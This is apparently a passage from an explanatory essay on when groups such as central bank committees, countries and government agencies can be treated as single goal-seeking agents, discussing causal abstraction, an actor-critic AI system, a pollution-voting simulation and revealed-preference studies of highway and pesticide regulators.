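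To exclude trivial cases, they add that the policy must change in response to at least one change elsewhere in the game. A thermostat that turns the heater on below 20 degrees doesn't meet this condition, because it has only one policy. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep turning it on as the room gets colder. A central bank that followed Taylor's rule mechanically would likewise keep raising interest rates even if higher rates began to push inflation up. Both systems are persistent, so this condition is stricter than persistence. A bank that noticed the change and reversed its rule would meet the condition.

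The extra condition doesn't exclude everything it should. A committee that changed its policy whenever football's offside rule changed would satisfy it and still count as maximising a constant utility function. So the tester also has to say in advance which utility function, or at least which kind, the committee is supposed to have.

Jørgensen and colleagues use *causal abstraction* to relate a collective to its members. They start with a detailed model in which every member is a player, and a simple one in which the collective is a single player. A mapping translates events in the detailed model, and changes to its mechanisms, into the terms of the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if it correctly predicts the effect of every change that the mapping covers.

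For example, suppose three of the central bank's twelve voters start to worry more about unemployment. In the dictionary, this might correspond to the committee giving unemployment a bit more weight. We can then work out the interest rate either from the twelve votes or from the choice of the committee as a single player with the new weight. If the two answers agree for this change and every other change in the dictionary, and the committee in the simple model is a rational player, we can treat the real committee as an agent.

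A theorem can also rule out collective agency. If no member would change their policy whatever happened in the rest of the game, the collective can't be a non-trivial agent. For example, if twelve committee members each vote by a formula they would never change, the committee can't adapt when the formulas stop working. The proof assumes that every situation in the simple model corresponds to one in the detailed model, and that the simple model preserves every difference in the information the collective acts on.

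The framework lets Kulveit model both citizens and countries as players in a game. It is less good at describing how individuals and collectives interact. For example, Kulveit describes a company that wants its employees to be more loyal, but the employees don't appear in the model in which the company is a player.

### An actor and a critic

Jørgensen and colleagues first apply the framework to a common type of AI system with two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately. So neither part is trying to get the reward, although the system as a whole seems to be.

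A government department could work similarly. Suppose a minister always builds whichever road the forecasting office rates highest, and the office cares only about being right. There are two possible roads. Each can leave the town busy, with an 80 per cent chance of new jobs, or quiet, with a 20 per cent chance. The northern road has a 25 per cent chance of making the town busy and the southern road a 75 per cent chance. An accurate office will rate them like this:

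- North: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35
- South: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

The minister builds the southern road, as a single agent who wanted jobs would. If the northern road becomes more likely to bring jobs, the office changes its ratings and the minister builds it instead.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in their simple actor-critic system, the two parts together always choose the action that a single reward-seeking agent would choose, whatever the probabilities are. A standard method for finding an agent's incentives, applied to the actor and the critic separately, suggests that neither has any reason to influence the state of the world (in the department's case, whether the town is busy). Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the pair could be modelled as a single agent, which does have such a reason, but they didn't explain why this was legitimate, as the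 new proof does.

The proof covers changes to the world and to the rewards, but not tampering with the critic, which the simple model leaves out. If a builder bribes the forecasting office to overrate the northern road, the department will build it, and an observer who thought of the department as a single agent whose goal is to create jobs will be surprised.

### When members want the same thing

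Even complete agreement about a goal doesn't guarantee that a collective will act as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an abstract example, which could describe two ministries that exchange files. Each ministry can use an old file format or a new one, and they value the results identically:

| | Second ministry uses old | Second ministry uses new |
|---|---|---|
| First ministry uses old | 1 | 0 |
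| First ministry uses new | 0 | 2 |

If both ministries use the old format, the value would fall from 1 to 0 if only one of them switched. They may stay with the old format forever, although a single agent in charge of both would always choose the new one. But if each ministry assumes that the other will adapt to whatever it does, both switch, and the single-agent model fits.

So it matters how the members reason as well as what they want. On Quinton's view, the ministries collectively want the new format because both of them do. But someone who predicted from this that they use the new format could easily be wrong. An email between the two ministries might be enough to make the prediction right.

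### Five countries and a thousand citizens

The two-part AI system fits the single-agent model exactly, but most collectives will fit it only roughly. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore tried to measure how well it works to treat a country as one agent, using a computer simulation in which countries vote on how much to pollute. There were five countries with between 99 and 412 citizens, 1,000 in all. Each citizen's utility was

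aq − bq² − dQ²

Here q is the pollution from the citizen's own country, and Q is the total from all five. The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second makes further pollution less and less worthwhile, and the third is the harm from everyone's pollution. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The experimenters then reduced a by different amounts for different people, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the resulting votes in all five countries.

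In the simple model, each country is a single player with a utility function of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². The best level for a country to choose is then

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

Suppose two identical countries have A = 12, B = 1 and D = 1. Each chooses 6 − Q, which gives 2 each and 4 in total. If a campaign in the first country reduces its A to 9, that country cuts its pollution to 1. The total falls to 3.5, so the second country raises its pollution from 2 to 2.5, although nobody there has changed their mind. An observer can predict this reaction by treating the countries as agents, but not by assuming that each has a habitual level of pollution.

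The simulated countries used three ways of voting:

- *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG): citizens report their utility functions, and the country picks the level with the highest total. A system of payments makes it worth everyone's while to report honestly. Roughly, those whose reports change the result pay for the harm this does to others.
- *Median voting*: the country adopts the median of the levels that its citizens want.
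- *Random dictator*: the country picks one citizen at random and does what that person wants.

The experimenters trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changed preferences to work out what each country's utility function would have to be, and then tested its predictions on 500 more. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before the preferences changed.

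| Voting method | Error when each country is one agent | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The VCG result was certain in advance, because adding formulas of the form aq − bq² − dQ² gives another formula of the same form. A country that maximises the total is therefore exactly the kind of agent that the simple model describes. The remaining error comes from the network. The median voting result is more interesting, because the median behaved almost as if it were maximising a function of this form, though nothing guarantees that it will.

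A country that draws its dictator at random pursues that person's aims perfectly consistently until the next draw. Treating the country as one agent fails because nobody can predict the next dictator, whose aims may be quite different. This is an extreme case of the succession that made American climate policy hard to describe as the policy of one agent.

The good results are less impressive than they look. The network took in the changes to all 1,000 citizens' preferences and produced a number for each country, A/B, that measures how much the country likes polluting. But for any pollution levels the five countries end up with, some set of five A/B values produces exactly those levels. So the assumption that countries are agents didn't rule out any result. A network that predicted pollution directly, without that assumption, might have done just as well, but Jørgensen and colleagues don't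 make that comparison.

A stricter test would let each country's number depend only on its own citizens. The number would then have to stay the same when people in other countries changed their minds, and the model would have to correctly predict the country's reaction, such as the rise from 2 to 2.5. The experimenters do something like this at an earlier stage, when they change preferences only in the other countries to estimate how strongly each country reacts to the total (D/B).

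They describe the simulation as a proof of concept and say that they preferred simplicity to realism. They call VCG voting unrealistic, and real citizens don't all have utility functions of the same shape. The 88.6 per cent figure for median voting therefore doesn't measure how close real countries are to being agents. But the experiment does show how one could compare voting methods, given realistic models of the voters.

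### Freeways and pesticides

Researchers can't change the preferences of a real agency's members a thousand times, so they have to use the decisions the agency happens to make. Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden* describes how one of the best-known attempts to do this began in 1965, when a graduate student at Berkeley asked McFadden for help with data on where California's highway department had put its freeways. The department had chosen between distinct routes, and economists then had no good tools for studying such choices.

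McFadden (1975), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, set out a method for inferring from an organisation's decisions a rule that it behaves "as if" it were following. McFadden's second paper under that title (1976) applied the method to the freeway routes. Methods of this type give each route a score, which is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight. For example, each million dollars of cost has a negative weight, and so does each home that the builders would have to demolish. The agency usually picks a route with a high score but sometimes doesn't, because the researcher can't measure everything that matters. In the most common version, the probability of picking a route is proportional to *e* (about 2.718) raised to its score. If two routes score 2 and 1, the agency picks the first with a probability of 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 per cent. The researcher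 then looks for the weights that make the agency's actual choices most likely.

The weights show how much of one thing the agency will give up for another. Suppose two routes differ only in that one costs a million dollars more but saves 20 homes, and the agency is equally likely to pick either. Then it is treating each home as worth 50,000 dollars, whether or not anyone at the agency has thought of that figure. McFadden tested how the agency weighed costs and benefits, how much it implicitly valued indirect ones, and whether politics influenced its choice of routes.

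This is a much better test than inventing a utility function afterwards, because a handful of weights can't fit a long list of unrelated decisions. It can also show that an agency's actual goal differs from its stated one. Officially, California had begun to put effects on local communities ahead of traffic and cost when choosing routes. If the weight on homes had stayed the same, we would have reason to doubt that its priorities had changed. It is less clear whose goal the method finds. A seven-member commission appointed by the governor made the final decision on each route, so the weights could reflect the priorities of the commission or of the engineers who advised it.

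A study of Norway shows that an agency can do badly on this kind of test. In *The barely revealed preference behind road investment priorities* (1997), Lasse Fridstrøm and Rune Elvik examined how the regional roads administration ranked competing projects within each county. Costs and benefits had a statistically significant but marginal effect on the rankings, and costs counted for more than benefits. Between two projects with the same benefit-cost ratio, the administration preferred the smaller. The study's models explained only a fairly small share of the rankings.

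So the Norwegian administration doesn't seem to have been trying to get the most benefit for its money. It may have had another goal, such as giving every district a new road now and then, which would explain the preference for small projects. To find out, one would have to add a measure of how long each district had been waiting and see whether this improved the predictions of the rankings. If nobody could find features that predicted the rankings, it would be reasonable to conclude that the administration had no single goal in choosing roads.

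American pesticide regulators did better. In *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992) studied the Environmental Protection Agency's decisions between 1975 and 1989 on whether to ban pesticides that cause cancer. The data covered 245 uses of 19 pesticides on food, according to Resources for the Future's *An analysis of EPA pesticide regulation*. Cropper and colleagues found that the agency did weigh risks against benefits, contrary to what some people had claimed, and that the involvement of interest groups also made an important difference.

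The influence of interest groups could mean that the agency was really seeking a quiet life, but it is also what we should expect if the agency was balancing risks and benefits, since a farmers' organisation that opposes a ban may be telling the agency something true about what the ban would cost. If the agency also gave way when the farmers complained loudly but had no new information, that would suggest it was seeking a quiet life.

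Even when the weights fit past decisions well, they may not show what the agency was trying to achieve. Suppose the highway department has always avoided expensive routes. The negative weight on cost fits both a goal of saving the public's money and a goal of protecting the department's own budget. If the federal government then offers to pay nine tenths of the bill, the department will keep avoiding expensive routes if it was trying to save the public's money, but will start choosing them if it was trying to protect its own budget.

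### Making a deal with a committee

Philip Pettit thinks that studies like these can't establish that a group is an agent. In *How to tell if a group is an agent*, he allows that more than one form of evidence can be relevant for a human being, but argues that in practice only evidence of interpersonal interaction, direct or indirect, can show that a group is an agent. The groups we recognise as agents can all make contracts and commitments, as people can. Pettit also argues that if members want their group to be as rational as an agent has to be, they must give it an identity and integrity of its own.

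The Federal Reserve's committee would do well on this standard, since its chairman makes promises on its behalf. If someone complains that the committee has broken a promise and it responds by explaining itself or changing course, it is behaving like something we can hold to its word. A traffic jam would fail because it can't make a promise or respond to a complaint.

Practical limits on observation lend Pettit's view some support. The Federal Reserve's committee normally makes only eight scheduled interest rate decisions a year, and nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis with a different president. With so few observations, several goals will often fit them all. Asking an organisation what it is trying to do, and seeing whether it sticks to its answer, can quickly narrow them down.

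But some groups seem to pursue goals without dealing with anyone outside. Companies in a secret price-fixing cartel will deny that the cartel exists, so customers can't make a contract with it. An investigator could still find that whenever one member lowers its prices, the others punish it until it raises them again. That would be good evidence that the cartel is trying to keep prices high. Pettit could reply that the members' commitments to one another are what make the cartel an agent. That may be right, but the investigator could work out what the cartel was seeking without knowing about those commitments.

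A group's ability to make commitments is also weak evidence about what its goals are. The Minerals Management Service could sign contracts and promise to enforce high safety standards, but people still disagree about whether it was trying to enforce them. Pettit's evidence is better for showing that we can hold a group to a promise. To find out whether the group is trying to keep the promise, we have to look at its decisions, as McFadden did.

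### Where to draw the line around the agent

*Agency is frame-dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) argues that whether something counts as an agent depends on the frame of reference. For example, a country with a random dictator looks like an agent to an observer who knows who the dictator is, but not to one who sees only the citizens' preferences. Likewise, we can treat the farmers' organisations as outside the pesticide regulator, so that their pressure is a disturbance the regulator should resist. Or we can treat the regulator and the farmers as a single system that produces pesticide rules, so that the farmers' pressure is part of how the system decides. These two systems could well be seeking different goals.

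Whether something is an agent depends on the frame we choose, but choosing the frame doesn't settle the answer. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger who walks forwards at 5 kilometres an hour on a train going at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground, and neither figure is a matter of opinion. Similarly, once we have decided to study the Environmental Protection Agency without the farmers, it is a matter of fact whether its decisions followed risks and benefits.

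The danger is that someone will choose the agent and goal after seeing the results. If the Federal Reserve's committee leaves rates alone while inflation stays at 4 per cent, a defender of the goal-seeking claim can always redraw the agent's boundary, perhaps by saying that the true agent was the committee and the Treasury together, seeking cheap government borrowing all along. That might be true, but the defender should then say beforehand what this larger agent will do when inflation falls and borrowing is still expensive.
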